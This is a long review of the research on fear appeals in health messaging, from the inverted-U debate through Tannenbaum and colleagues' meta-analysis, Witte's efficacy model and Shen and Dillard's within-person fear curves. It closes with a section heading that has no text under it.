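Defenders of the inverted U can accept all these averages and still say that the experiments never frightened people enough to reach the downturn. An ethics board is unlikely to let a researcher terrify students, and a leaflet is unlikely to cause that much fear anyway. If every level of fear tested lies on the rising side of the curve, pooling the studies will produce a straight line however many there are.

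Boster and Mongeau anticipated this argument. If it were right, they said, fear should help in experiments that compare mild with moderate messages and hurt in those that compare moderate with strong ones. They pointed to experiments that found the opposite. Fear helped in Chu's roundworm talks, which ran from moderate to strong. It hurt in the dental lectures and in Janis and Terwilliger's smoking messages, which Boster and Mongeau judged to run only from mild to moderate.

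This is a good reply to anyone who cites the dental lectures as evidence that extreme fear persuades less. The Chu example is weaker, because his messages were all so frightening that the three groups of children reported similar levels of fear. The stronger talks therefore probably persuaded more of them for some other reason, such as the information about how likely and how harmful the worms were.

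The objection was still being raised in 2026, when Li, whose study of Zhihu threads found an inverted U in negative emotion, wrote that it remains unclear whether earlier experiments used strong doses of fear or only low to moderate ones. Participants' fear ratings don't settle the question. Average fear in the sunscreen experiment was below the midpoint of the scale, but that suggests the messages were mild only if serious fear starts at the midpoint.

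### Comparing leaflets with hurricanes

In *How Scary Are Threat Appeals?* (2020), James Price Dillard and Shu Scott Li proposed judging people's fear by whether it matches the fear that people report after terrible events, rather than by whether it passes the middle of a scale. They compared studies of fear after wars, terrorist attacks, epidemics, criminal assaults, earthquakes and hurricanes with studies of fear after experimental messages about disease, drugs, road safety, crime and the environment.

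Fear of real events can be compared with fear caused by messages because researchers often measure fear without mentioning its cause. A typical question asks how fearful someone feels, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very), and works equally well for a hurricane and a leaflet about chlamydia. Dillard and Li converted the answers in each sample into a score for the intensity of fear, written Δ. The average score was 2.15 for messages (80 samples, 6,738 people) and 2.01 for real events (19 samples, 4,928 people).

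Dillard and Li say in their SPSP article that the match held across types of event and message topics. They argue that the experiments were therefore a strong test of the inverted U after all. If messages frighten people as much as disasters do, and persuasion still doesn't fall, there is no reason to expect it to fall at high levels of fear. They advise anyone who wants people to eat healthily to replace "keeps the doctor away" with "keeps the grim reaper away".

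People who lived through a hurricane don't report being more frightened than people who read a leaflet, which undermines the claim that experimental messages produce hardly any fear. But there are at least two explanations, and only the first supports Dillard and Li. The leaflets may have been as frightening as the disasters, or people may use the same scale differently in different settings. Someone in a laboratory may circle 5 because the message was frightening for a leaflet, while someone whose roof has blown off may circle only 5 because her neighbour lost a whole house. Nobody in these studies experienced both a leaflet and a hurricane, so the scores can't separate the two explanations.

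The second explanation seems at least partly right. Many people flee an approaching hurricane, but few leave a room because someone is handing out a pamphlet on chlamydia. They could be fleeing because the hurricane is an immediate physical danger rather than because it frightens them more, but the difference in behavior still makes it hard to accept equal scores as proof of equal fear. Surveys taken after a disaster also include many people who weren't badly affected, and some people may answer after their worst fear has passed. Both would lower the disaster score and make the messages look more frightening by comparison.

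Even if Dillard and Li interpret the scores correctly, the scores measure the level of fear in a sample, and testing for a downturn requires comparing doses. An experiment with two very frightening messages could miss the peak as easily as one with two mild messages. It would help to know how many of the 80 samples came from experiments that compared the persuasiveness of a frightening message with that of an even more frightening one. The 2015 meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues found that experiments with three or more doses are rare.

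Dillard and Li rely on the earlier meta-analyses for the claim that persuasion rises in proportion to fear. Their own comparison shows that people were afraid, with fear averaging 2.15 across 80 samples. That average would be the same whether persuasion kept rising with fear, levelled off or fell.

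## The case that persuasion levels off

In a 2015 meta-analysis, Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled experiments that compared a very frightening message with a fairly frightening one, and found no difference on average. They concluded that beyond some point extra fear stops helping but doesn't start to hurt. If they are right, Janis was wrong about very frightening messages, and a campaign need not always be as frightening as possible.

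### What the meta-analysis covered

Tannenbaum and colleagues searched two databases of psychological and medical research up to February 2015, checked the reference lists of earlier reviews and asked researchers for unpublished results. They included experiments that showed one group a message designed to frighten them, showed another group something less frightening or nothing, and measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. They excluded studies that only correlated people's fear with what they did. They also needed enough statistics to calculate an effect size. They requested missing statistics for 39 articles but got usable data for only three.

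Of 430 candidate articles, 127 met these rules. They contained 248 separate samples with 27,372 people, whose average age was about 23. University students made up 145 of the samples, so the findings apply better to the flu leaflet than to a campaign aimed at pensioners.

The average effect was d = 0.29, as mentioned earlier. In a dissertation on the same data, Tannenbaum also reports the effect separately for attitudes (0.23), intentions (0.31) and behaviour (0.27). Boster and Mongeau had found that fear affected behaviour much less than attitudes, but that pattern doesn't appear in this larger collection.

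The 0.29 comes from comparing only two groups in each experiment, so it can't show the shape of the relation. Sorting the results by type of comparison group doesn't reveal it either. If more fear always persuaded more, a frightening message should beat no message by more than it beats a mild one. Tannenbaum found effects of about 0.25 against mild messages, 0.34 against neutral ones and 0.23 against none, and called this surprising. The experiments that used neutral texts may have had stronger messages or differed in some other way.

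### Strong fear against moderate fear

Tannenbaum and colleagues tested the shape of the relation between fear and persuasion by comparing the strongest and middle doses of fear in the 21 samples that had at least three. The samples came from 11 articles, and about 3,200 people saw one of the two doses. The strongest message should do better than the middle one if the relation is linear, and worse if it is an inverted U.

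The average difference was −0.05, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24 and an I² of 93%. Tannenbaum and colleagues suggested that depicted fear has a maximum effective value, beyond which more makes no difference. They told practitioners that going beyond moderate fear has no value but does no harm. They added that 21 samples is a small number and that future research should confirm the result.

The interval is too wide to support that advice. If persuasion rose in a straight line by 0.29 from the least to the most frightening dose, the step from moderate to strong would add about 0.15. Both that gain and a loss of 0.2, which would be a serious downturn, are well inside the interval. So the test doesn't rule out either of the theories it was meant to decide between.

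Tannenbaum's dissertation gives a narrower interval for the same 21 samples, calculated differently. A fixed-effects analysis assumes every experiment measures the same true effect, so it gives large experiments much more weight than small ones. A random-effects analysis assumes the true effect differs between experiments, so it weights them more evenly and usually gives a wider interval. The table shows the effect of strong fear compared with moderate fear under each assumption.

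| Outcome | Samples | Fixed effects | Random effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| All combined | 21 | 0.02 (−0.05 to 0.09) | −0.05 (−0.34 to 0.24) |
| Attitudes | 8 | 0.06 (−0.11 to 0.22) | 0.05 (−0.27 to 0.36) |
| Intentions | 9 | −0.08 (−0.17 to 0.02) | −0.09 (−0.29 to 0.11) |
| Behaviour | 10 | 0.15 (0.04 to 0.25) | −0.04 (−0.63 to 0.56) |

The random-effects column is the better guide, because an I² of 93% means that the experiments weren't all measuring the same effect. The fixed-effects result for all outcomes is therefore weaker evidence for a plateau than it looks, even though its interval excludes the 0.15 that a straight line would predict. For behaviour, the fixed-effects analysis suggests that stronger messages get more people to act, mostly because Chu's large roundworm experiment carries so much weight, while the random-effects analysis is consistent with a large gain or a large loss.

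### The 21 comparisons

Among the samples Tannenbaum and colleagues list, the strongest message did better than the moderate one in nine, worse in ten and exactly the same in two. Most of the differences could be chance, since several samples had fewer than 20 people per dose. Judging by their sizes, three gains and three losses are unlikely to be chance, though one of the losses is borderline.

Two of the three gains come from Chu's experiment, which Tannenbaum and colleagues split into three samples according to how effective the talk made the drug sound. They report the difference between the strongest and moderate talks, and the difference between the strongest talk and the comparison group. Subtracting the first from the second gives the step from the comparison group to the moderate talk.

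| How effective the drug sounded | From comparison group to moderate talk | From moderate to strongest talk |
|---|---|---|
| Least | −0.70 | +1.06 |
| Medium | +0.70 | −0.18 |
| Most | +1.35 | +0.36 |

When the drug sounded least effective, fewer children wanted it after the moderate talk than in the comparison group, but more wanted it after the strongest talk. This is the opposite of an inverted U. The middle row shows a slight inverted U, and the bottom row rises throughout but more slowly at the end. Something other than fear may explain Chu's results.

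The other experiments don't show a consistent shape either. In one by Burnett (1981), the moderate message beat the comparison group by 0.55 and the strongest beat the moderate by 0.51, which is close to a straight line. Thornton, Rossiter and White (2000) tested how anti-speeding advertisements affected people's intentions. The moderate version did about as well as the comparison group, but the strongest did worse than the moderate one by 0.72. This experiment had more than fifty people per dose, which makes it one of the better pieces of evidence for a downturn.

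The remaining loss that chance doesn't easily explain, 0.26, comes from a study of drug messages by Smart and Fejer (1974). Tannenbaum and colleagues attribute it to people who didn't use marijuana. But they list non-users as the smaller group here, with 241 people, and as the larger group elsewhere, with 856, so the labels have probably been switched. If so, the stronger message did worse among marijuana users, as Stuteville would have expected of people with a habit to defend.

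### An implausible result

By far the largest difference in the list is −2.58, from Leventhal, Singer and Jones's tetanus experiment. The sample was students who had already had a tetanus shot, 29 in the strongest-fear group and 30 in the moderate-fear group. The unweighted average of all 21 differences is −0.06, and without this one it is +0.06.

The figure of −2.58 is hard to believe. Tannenbaum and colleagues record it as an effect on behaviour, and they convert odds ratios into effect sizes by dividing their logarithms by 1.81. If the behaviour was getting vaccinated, −2.58 would mean that something like 90% of the moderate-fear group and 8% of the strong-fear group went to the health centre. But Leventhal and his colleagues reported that the level of fear made no difference to how many students got vaccinated.

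It's also unclear whether the experiment belongs in the test. According to Anecdote, Leventhal made only two booklets, and Tannenbaum and colleagues meant to exclude studies with only a high dose, a low dose and a neutral control group. For the same students, they compared the most frightening message with the comparison group, using attitudes and intentions instead of behaviour, and found a gain of 0.36. The −2.58 could be a copying error or refer to some other measure, and only the original data would settle it.

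Leaving this sample out and pooling the other 20 with random effects gives an average of about 0.07, with an interval from roughly −0.1 to 0.25. This looks a little better for strong messages, but it still doesn't show that persuasion levels off, because the interval includes the 0.15 that a straight line predicts, as well as no effect and a small loss.

### What an average near zero can hide

Suppose a health service tests its ventilator story against a milder leaflet. The story makes calm students more willing to get vaccinated than the leaflet does, by 0.4 standard deviations, and makes anxious students less willing by the same amount. The service should print both and try to get the right one to each group. But if there are equal numbers of calm and anxious students, the average difference is zero, and the service might conclude that it doesn't matter which one it prints.

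The 21 samples seem to include differences of this kind. Without the −2.58, the I² is still about 80%, and the true effects in the other experiments would have a standard deviation of roughly 0.35. If those effects follow a bell curve around an average of 0.07, strong fear would persuade less than moderate fear in about four in ten experiments like these, and more in the rest. Four in ten is a rough guess, because some of the spread may also come from mistakes in the data. It is hard to know in advance which kind of experiment a new campaign will resemble.

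Some experiments included more than one sample, and comparing those samples suggests who might react differently. Hill and Gardner (1980) separated men who tend to push threatening thoughts away from men who tend to dwell on them. Compared with the moderate message, the strongest one made almost no difference in the first group (−0.07) and did better in the second (0.65). Beck and Davis (1978) found a gain of 0.28 among people with little interest in the topic and a loss of 0.45 among those with a lot. These groups had at most 16 people per dose, so the differences are ideas to test in larger experiments rather than findings.

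A null average also doesn't show a plateau unless persuasion rose beforehand. Tannenbaum and colleagues rely on the 0.29 to show the rise, but that figure comes from all 248 samples, most of which provide no evidence about moderate doses. In the 19 samples that remain without Leventhal's two, the strongest message beat the comparison group by only 0.09 on an unweighted average, and about 0.06 of that came from the step between moderate and strong. So in the experiments that could show persuasion levelling off, there was hardly any rise before the moderate dose. These averages are crude, but they suggest that the three-dose experiments are an unusual group, and a curve that combines their results with those of other experiments may not describe any real audience.

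Two of the 19 have effects of exactly 0.00 on both comparisons, which real data rarely produce. Researchers who pool studies sometimes enter a zero when an article only reports that a difference wasn't significant. If that happened here, the results would look flatter than they were.

Tannenbaum and colleagues also leave open why strong and moderate messages did equally well. Extra fear may add nothing, or the strong messages may not have frightened people more than the moderate ones. They recommend experiments that test a wide range of doses and measure how much fear people feel.

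### Did the analysis find any backfire?

Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that fear appeals did not backfire in any of the circumstances they examined. They sorted the samples by topic, audience, type of advice and so on, and found no category with an average effect clearly below zero. But a category's average effect can be positive even if some messages in it did harm.

According to Tannenbaum's dissertation, 12 of the 248 samples had a significantly negative effect. Chance alone would produce about six if fear appeals made no difference, and fewer than that given that most samples had a positive effect. Some of the 12 therefore probably reflect messages that did worse than the alternative, though these may include downturns as well as backfire. Still, 12 in 248 is a small share, which supports the view that frightening messages rarely do worse than what they are compared with.

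Tannenbaum and colleagues' collection includes Janis and Feshbach's 1954 follow-up but not the 1953 lecture experiment that started the dispute, even though that experiment tested three doses of fear. Including it would have added another negative comparison to the 21 but wouldn't have moved the average very far.

### How the result became evidence for a straight line

People often cite the 2015 paper as proof that more fear persuades more, partly because the team's first public account of the project reported that. In the conference summary *Do Scare Tactics Work?*, Tannenbaum wrote that the team had found "a positive, linear effect of fear". By then they had collected 132 papers, with 278 samples and 29,966 people. The summary gives no details of the test. The published paper criticises earlier analyses for drawing conclusions about the shape of the effect from studies that compared only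 two levels of fear, so the change in the team's finding probably came from using a stricter test.

Tannenbaum and colleagues describe their findings inconsistently. Their table of hypotheses lists the linear model as having partial support and the inverted U as unsupported, though the comparison of strong with moderate fear counts equally against both. In the discussion they write that "strictly speaking, we did not find support for either model". In the conclusion they recommend messages that depict "relatively high amounts of fear". They mean more fear than the comparison group saw, which could be a moderate amount, but a hurried reader would probably take it as advice to be as frightening as possible.

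### Missing studies and other critics

Tannenbaum and colleagues checked in several ways whether missing studies had inflated their average. When journals publish small studies only if they find an effect, published small studies tend to show larger effects than big ones, so the team tested whether effect size was correlated with precision. The correlation was −0.02, which gives no sign of this bias. The effects also followed a bell curve, and the 22 samples not published in journals averaged 0.32, compared with 0.28 for the 226 that were.

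These checks are reassuring but not conclusive. The test for small studies works poorly when true effects differ as much as they do here, and results can still form a bell curve when many disappointing ones are missing. Nearly all of the 22 samples from outside journals came from dissertations, and the interval around their average runs from 0.00 to 0.63. The checks were also run on the whole collection, not separately on the 21 three-dose samples, where missing studies could distort the shape of the relationship between fear and persuasion. For example, a researcher who tested three doses and found no pattern might have reported only the two that differed. There seems to be no published re-analysis of the 21 samples, and the 2022 meta-analysis by Bigsby and Albarracín examined efficacy information rather than dose.

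The most persistent critics question whether fear appeals work at all. According to *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?*, Ruiter and colleagues reviewed sixty years of research and concluded that building people's confidence in the remedy and in themselves protects them better than frightening them. Kok and colleagues later argued that fear appeals succeed only in rare cases. According to *Change of risk behaviour in young people*, they drew on studies of frightening pictures on cigarette packets and found the positive results unconvincing because the researchers hadn't accounted for whether smokers felt able to quit. Several other researchers replied that Kok and colleagues' view of the literature was one-sided. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* lists seven published comments, including one co-written by Dolores Albarracín, who also co-wrote the 2015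 meta-analysis.

This exchange doesn't settle what happens between moderate and strong fear, since both sides were arguing about whether threats are worthwhile in general. But if Kok and colleagues are right that confidence determines how people respond to a threat, the 21 samples should be sorted by what the audience believed about the remedy before they are averaged. Only Chu's experiment can be sorted this way, and only roughly. Its three groups of children responded in three different ways.

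## The case that it depends on seeing a way out

Chu's schoolchildren reacted to the growing danger in three different ways, depending on how effective the talk made the drug sound. In 1992 Kim Witte, a communication researcher, published a theory in which audiences generally behave this way. Her extended parallel process model borrows Leventhal's distinction between controlling the danger and controlling the fear, and adds the condition Rogers had found missing, which determines which of the two people do.

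*Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* describes how people respond to a threat. They first judge how severe it is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems serious, they judge whether they can do what the message recommends and whether it will work. If they think both are true, they control the danger; otherwise they control their fear, for instance by deciding that they can text safely while driving.

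### Two audiences, two curves

In Witte's model, persuasion rises with threat as long as people feel that their efficacy exceeds it, and falls once the threat seems greater.

As a simple illustration, let T be how threatening the danger seems and E how able people feel to deal with it, both from 0 to 10. Suppose persuasion equals T until T reaches E, then drops one point for each further point of threat, which makes it 2E − T. People who see no message score 0. The table compares an audience with high efficacy (E = 8) and one with low efficacy (E = 3).

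| Perceived threat | High efficacy | Low efficacy | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 8 | 8 | −2 | 3 |

In the model, persuasion rises in a straight line with threat for the high-efficacy audience. For the low-efficacy audience, it follows an inverted U that peaks at a threat of 3 and then falls below zero, so the strongest message backfires. McGuire's formula cannot produce values below zero. If an experimenter mixes equal numbers from both audiences, average persuasion rises and then levels off. The model could therefore explain why some researchers find a straight line, some a downturn and some a plateau.

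This flexibility is also a weakness, as it was for Janis's family of curves. Witte's model is easier to test than Janis's, because researchers can measure people's sense of efficacy beforehand or try to change it. But threat and efficacy have no common scale. Rating both the threat and the remedy 5 out of 7 doesn't make them equal, so researchers can't calculate in advance where the curve should turn. They instead test a looser prediction, that a stronger threat helps when efficacy is high and has no effect or does harm when it is low.

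### Six experiments

To test even the looser prediction, an experimenter has to vary threat and efficacy separately. The health service would need four flu leaflets, a mild and a frightening one that both say vaccination is free and effective, and the same two without that passage. If the frightening version improves on the mild one by more in one pair than in the other, statisticians call the difference an interaction.

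Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, reviewed the studies in earlier meta-analyses and some others, keeping only those that used this four-way design and measured behaviour. Six studies qualified. The behaviour requirement was hard to meet because most researchers in this field measure only intentions. When Bigsby and Albarracín later looked for experiments that varied both threat and efficacy, and accepted intentions as well as behaviour, they found 15 articles.

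Peters and colleagues found an interaction between threat and efficacy. A stronger threat changed behaviour by d = 0.31 when efficacy was high, and stronger efficacy changed behaviour by d = 0.71 when the threat was high. Bigsby and Albarracín describe the 0.31 differently, as what high efficacy adds to a frightening message. If the figures are right, a writer who has already frightened people gains more by giving them a better way out than by frightening them further.

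Fear backfires if strong threats persuade less than mild ones when efficacy is low. Peters and colleagues concluded that threat had an effect only when efficacy was high, which is a weaker claim than that it did harm when efficacy was low. Tannenbaum and colleagues nevertheless cite the analysis as finding negative effects. Its six studies are too few to distinguish no effect from a modest loss with any confidence, and two levels of threat are too few to show where persuasion starts to fall.

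### Does a warning without a remedy backfire?

In their 2015 meta-analysis, Tannenbaum and colleagues distinguished two versions of the idea that efficacy matters. In the strong version, frightening messages backfire if they don't include any statement that the remedy works or that people can manage it. In the weak version, those messages merely persuade less than messages that include one. The average effect was 0.43 (interval 0.31 to 0.55) in the 92 samples where the frightening message included such a statement, and 0.21 (0.13 to 0.29) in the 154 where it didn't.

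The result supports the weak version. Frightening messages had about half as much effect without an efficacy statement, but the whole interval for that effect is above zero. If leaving out the statement usually made a warning backfire, the average effect over the 154 samples should have been negative.

This result damages Witte's model less than it seems to, because the model is about what people believe, and the team could sort samples only by what the messages said. A tetanus leaflet that doesn't say the vaccine works still reaches readers who assume it does. So the 154 samples probably include many audiences who already saw a way out, and their average effect could be 0.21 even if the messages backfired among those who didn't.

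The 2015 paper also contains a better test, although the team didn't analyse it as one. It lists separate results for groups within the same experiment that received more or less encouraging information about efficacy or coping. Thirteen articles allow 16 such comparisons, taking the least and most encouraging versions where an experiment had several. The frightening message had an unweighted average effect of 0.69 in the most encouraged groups and 0.09 in the least encouraged, and it did better in the more encouraged group in 14 of the 16 comparisons. This gap is much wider than the one between 0.43 and 0.21, presumably because many of these experimenters actively discouraged the low-efficacy group instead of leaving people to their own beliefs.

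Among the 16 least encouraged groups, the frightening message did worse than its comparison in nine, but none of those losses is large enough to rule out chance. The interval around the average effect of 0.09 runs from about −0.2 to 0.4, so a modest loss is possible as well as a gain. The most dramatic pair of results came from an experiment by Smalec and Klingle, who tried to persuade people with bulimia to seek help. The stronger threat had an effect of 1.40 when the message called asking for help easy and −0.60 when it called it difficult, but each figure comes from only 22 people. The pair with the most people, more than 270 on each side, came from Wong and Cappella's experiment on smoking, where the threat had an effect of 0.81 with high efficacy and −0.01 with low efficacy.

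The best reading of these comparisons is that, on average, fear has roughly no effect on people who see no way out, so frightening them would waste a campaign but not backfire.

### Mongeau's objection

Based on their 2000 meta-analysis, Witte and Allen advised pairing strong threats with equally strong efficacy messages. Tannenbaum and colleagues quote them as writing that fear appeals "work only when accompanied by" efficacy messages. Mongeau, who co-wrote the 1984 meta-analysis with Boster, objected that this advice doesn't follow from Witte and Allen's data.

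Invented scores show how the gap could arise. Suppose a mild threat with a weak remedy scores 20, and strengthening either the threat or the remedy adds 10, regardless of the other. The strong threat with the strong remedy then gets the highest score, 40, so a researcher might recommend it. But the strong threat with the weak remedy scores 30, which still beats the 20 for the mild threat with the weak remedy. So the strongest pair doing best doesn't show that a threat needs a remedy to work. To show that, a study would have to find that strengthening the threat has no effect, or lowers the score, when the remedy is weak.

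Bigsby and Albarracín describe results from Witte and Allen that fit the view that the effects of threat and efficacy simply add together. Statements about response efficacy and self-efficacy were each independently associated with more persuasion, with correlations of 0.12 to 0.17. To test the combination, Witte and Allen sorted messages into four groups, by high or low threat and high or low efficacy, and compared them using a standard analysis of variance rather than the version designed for meta-analysis. Another meta-analysis, by de Hoog and colleagues in 2007, estimated interactions between threat and response efficacy at 0.09 to 0.14, none of them distinguishable from zero.

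Those estimates are small but positive, so they are compatible with Peters and colleagues but suggest that the interaction is weaker in a broader set of studies. The within-experiment comparisons above suggest a larger interaction. The difference probably depends partly on how hard each experimenter tried to lower people's confidence.

### Which kind of efficacy matters?

According to Witte's model and related ones, writers should cover both kinds of efficacy, that the remedy works and that readers can manage it. Bigsby and Albarracín tested whether both are necessary. They pooled 158 comparisons with 19,736 people, using only intentions and behaviour as outcomes. Coders recorded whether each frightening message encouraged readers about each kind of efficacy, discouraged them, or left the subject out. The table shows how much better the frightening message did than a milder message or none.

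| Information in the frightening message | Comparisons | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| The remedy works | 81 | 0.35 |
| The remedy may not work | 17 | 0.23 |
| Nothing on whether it works | 60 | 0.18 |
| Readers can manage it | 44 | 0.29 |
| Readers will find it hard | 10 | 0.09 |
| Nothing on whether they can manage it | 104 | 0.31 |

Only the assurance that the remedy works made a reliable difference. Telling readers that they could manage it had no detectable added effect. Discouraging information didn't make messages backfire. The lowest estimate, 0.09 for messages that called the action hard, has an interval from −0.05 to 0.23 and comes from ten comparisons. Bigsby and Albarracín suggest that researchers may write more persuasive messages for the frightening condition than for the comparison condition, which would raise every estimate and could hide a small backfire effect.

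They also checked the result in 19 comparisons where everyone saw a highly frightening message and the experimenters varied the efficacy information. People who got positive efficacy information did better than those who got none or got discouraging information, by 0.79 on average. This is close to the 0.71 from the six behavioural studies and far larger than the usual effect of adding fear. The gain was 0.73 when messages covered only whether the remedy works and 0.81 when they covered both kinds of efficacy, a difference easily explained by chance.

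Bigsby and Albarracín advise writers to always say that the remedy works, which seems right. Their evidence against self-efficacy is weaker. Only one article they pooled, by Wurtele and Maddux on exercise, varied self-efficacy information separately from response efficacy. They also say that frightening messages with both kinds of information were no better than messages with neither, but the statistic they cite measures whether combining the two adds anything beyond their separate effects, so it can be zero even when a message with both does well.

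A message meant to raise self-efficacy may also fail to do so. One sentence telling a smoker that quitting is easy probably won't convince him, whereas one telling him that a vaccine works might. Sheeran and colleagues' 2014 meta-analysis, which Bigsby and Albarracín summarise, looked at interventions that changed what people believed. Those that raised only response efficacy had an effect of 0.38, and those that raised self-efficacy as well had an effect of 0.98. The figures come from different sets of studies, seven or eight in each, so other differences may explain the gap.

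### The false belief in fear appeals

The critics who put the most weight on efficacy came to oppose any use of fear. In *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence: the false belief in fear appeals* (2018), Kok, Peters and colleagues concluded that the evidence "does not support positive effects of fear appeals". Like Witte, they expected people who don't feel able to cope to become defensive, so a warning aimed at such people should achieve nothing or make matters worse. They thought this group included smokers.

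Malouff (2018), in *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?*, identified two claims that Kok and colleagues' argument depends on. The first is that no convincing experiment shows fear working without high self-efficacy, and the second is that smokers have low self-efficacy for quitting. He agreed that experiments are a good way to establish causes and that behaviour is the most important thing to change. But he disputed how low smokers' self-efficacy is, thought there were other ways to show causation, and said that Kok and colleagues neglected both prevention and the stages of quitting. Prevention matters here because a teenager who has never smoked can follow advice not to smoke by doing nothing, so his self-efficacy is presumably high.

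White and Albarracín (2018), in *Investigating Belief Falsehood*, replied that frightening messages do change behaviour in laboratory experiments. The 2015 meta-analysis supports this, with an average effect on behaviour of 0.27. Bigsby and Albarracín report that the overall effect on behaviour in Peters and colleagues' analysis was only 0.11 across eight comparisons, which was not distinguishable from zero. The two results don't conflict much, because eight comparisons can easily miss an effect of 0.27.

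Critics and defenders ended up closer together than their papers' titles suggest. Both accepted that threats have at best small effects on people who doubt they can act, unless something else raises their confidence. They still disagreed about whether warning such people leaves them worse off than not warning them, and about how many such people there are.

### What would settle it

By the standard they used to choose their six studies, Peters and colleagues should give up their view if strong warnings get more people to act than mild ones among those who doubt the remedy or their ability to carry it out. Tannenbaum and colleagues, who found no backfire, should accept the strong hypothesis if people with these doubts reliably do worse after a warning than without one.

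A single experiment could test both, but Bigsby and Albarracín note that researchers consider it unethical to lower people's confidence on purpose, which may be why there is so little evidence on discouraging messages. Researchers could avoid the problem by recruiting people who already lack confidence, such as smokers who have failed to quit several times. They would randomly assign these smokers to no warning or to a mild, moderate or strong one, do the same with confident smokers, and count how many had quit some months later. Measuring confidence beforehand would also answer Malouff's doubt about how confident smokers are.

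This design could show whether fear helps one group and harms the other, although the groups would differ in more than confidence. It would also need about 400 people per dose, or 3,200 across the eight groups, to have a good chance of detecting a loss of 0.2. The median low-efficacy sample in the 16 comparisons above had about 44 people, including those who didn't see the frightening message.

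## The case that both shapes are real

Even a large experiment on confident and unconfident smokers would compare people who received different warnings, not show how each smoker's fear changes while reading a leaflet. Shen and Dillard argue that the 1953 drive model was about this change within each person, and that researchers spent the next sixty years testing something else. If they are right, fear that rises and then falls could persuade people, even though the most frightened people are also the most persuaded.

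In the drive model, relief from fear persuades people, so researchers can only test the model by measuring each person's fear several times. Most measured it once, after the message, and some also measured it before the message. Neither method shows whether anyone's fear fell before they were persuaded.

Janis added to the confusion. Shen and Dillard point out that his 1967 family of curves replaced a change within one person with a difference between people.

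The two versions also need different graphs. The usual inverted U compares different people, with fear along the bottom and persuasion up the side. A within-person graph has time along the bottom and fear up the side, so an inverted U means only that someone became frightened and then calmed down. Because this graph doesn't show persuasion, researchers have to check separately whether people whose fear took that shape were more persuaded. An inverted U on one graph is therefore no evidence for an inverted U on the other.

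### Three people with the same fear score

Shen and Dillard imagine three people who read the same warning and whose fear peaks at 3.25 on a scale from 0 to 4. The other numbers in the table below are invented to fit their descriptions.

| Person | Before the message | After the threat | After the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 3.25 | 3.25 | 1.00 |
| E | 0.50 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| F | 3.25 | 1.00 | 3.25 |

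D was already frightened, and the advice calmed him. The threat frightened E, and the advice did not calm her. F calmed down during the threat and became frightened again at the advice, as might happen to someone who cares little about flu but dreads needles. Under the drive model, D should be the most likely to accept the advice, and E should look for another way to feel better, such as deciding that the danger is exaggerated. But if each fills in one questionnaire afterwards and reports the most fear they felt, all three score 3.25.

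The example depends on people reporting their peak. Shen and Dillard's evidence for this is an experiment by John Rossiter and Jennifer Thornton (2004), in which one group rated each road-safety film once and another rated the films continuously. The single ratings and the peaks of the continuous ratings correlated at 0.71. Different people gave the two kinds of rating, so the correlation is presumably across the films, and there were only seven, too few to show much.

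In a larger test with mixed results, *Fear Responses to Threat Appeals*, Dillard, Li and colleagues (2017) had 418 people read a message about bowel cancer screening. The single questionnaire score was a poor guide to how afraid a person was at their peak or at the end, though it followed the same pattern. People such as D and E might therefore give different answers in practice. But a single score still can't record a rise and a fall, which is enough for Shen and Dillard's argument.

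### Fitting a curve to one person's fear

Suppose a student rates her fear before reading a leaflet (t = 0), after the part about the threat (t = 1) and after the part about the advice (t = 2). A growth curve describes her three ratings with the equation fear = a + bt + ct². Here a is her starting level, b is how steeply her fear rises at first, and c is the curve's bend, which is negative for an inverted U.

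Shen and Dillard fitted such curves to Dillard and Anderson's experiment on flu vaccination, in which 361 students rated their fear at these three points. The averages were 0.30, 1.29 and 0.54, and the curve through them is 0.30 + 1.86t − 0.87t². The size of the bend, 0.87, is the middle average minus the mean of the other two.

In effect, the researchers test whether students whose fear curves bend more think better of vaccination afterwards. They estimate the curves and the link to persuasion together to allow for random error in students' answers.

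Students whose bend was one standard deviation larger had attitudes about 0.16 standard deviations more favourable. Peak fear had no separate link to attitude, but students with higher peaks increased their intention to get vaccinated more (coefficient 0.12). Shen and Dillard concluded that both relations exist in the same people, and that no existing theory predicted this. They called the re-analysis "more in the nature of a demonstration than a strong empirical generalization".

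### Was it the relief?

The bend is an awkward measure of relief because it also increases with peak fear. It is 1 for a student whose fear goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0, but also for a student whose fear goes from 0 to 2 and stays there, with no relief. The model also includes how steeply each student's fear rose at first, which should help distinguish the two cases, but it relies on only three answers from each student.

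Dillard and Anderson had already looked for an effect of relief in the same data. In *The role of fear in persuasion* (2004), they reported that the rise in fear and its peak both predicted persuasion, but its later decline had no discernible effect. Shen and Dillard objected that this analysis could use only half of the curve at a time, the rise or the fall.

Shen and Dillard's published correlations allow a simple check that uses both peak fear and fear at the end. If relief persuades, then among students with the same peak fear, those who ended up calmer should be more persuaded, but they barely were. With peak fear held constant, the coefficient for fear at the end was −0.03 for attitude and −0.05 for the change in intention, and chance could easily produce anything within about 0.12 of zero. The coefficients for peak fear were about 0.2 for both outcomes. This check doesn't correct for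 errors in people's answers, but the fear ratings were reliable enough that a correction should make little difference. So the flu data are better evidence that fear persuades than that relief does.

The curve itself is also less certain than it looks. A curve of this kind fits any three points perfectly, so Shen and Dillard couldn't test the shape on its own. Their larger model, which added perceived threat, efficacy and persuasion, fitted badly until they changed which factors influenced which. The changes were reasonable, but Shen and Dillard made them after seeing the data. Their published equation, 0.30 + 1.25t − 0.52t², gives average fear of 1.03 after the threat and 0.72 after the advice, a flatter curve than the one students reported.

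Shen and Dillard then split the students by how much they feared needles. The bend predicted attitude among those who feared needles more (0.28) but not clearly among the rest (0.07). They found it odd that the needle-averse students' fear fell more after a passage recommending an injection. But according to their equations, both groups' fear ended at the same level (0.69), and the needle-averse students' fear fell more because it had peaked higher. So this comparison can't separate the effect of relief from that of peak fear either.

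### Floss, colonoscopies and cigarette labels

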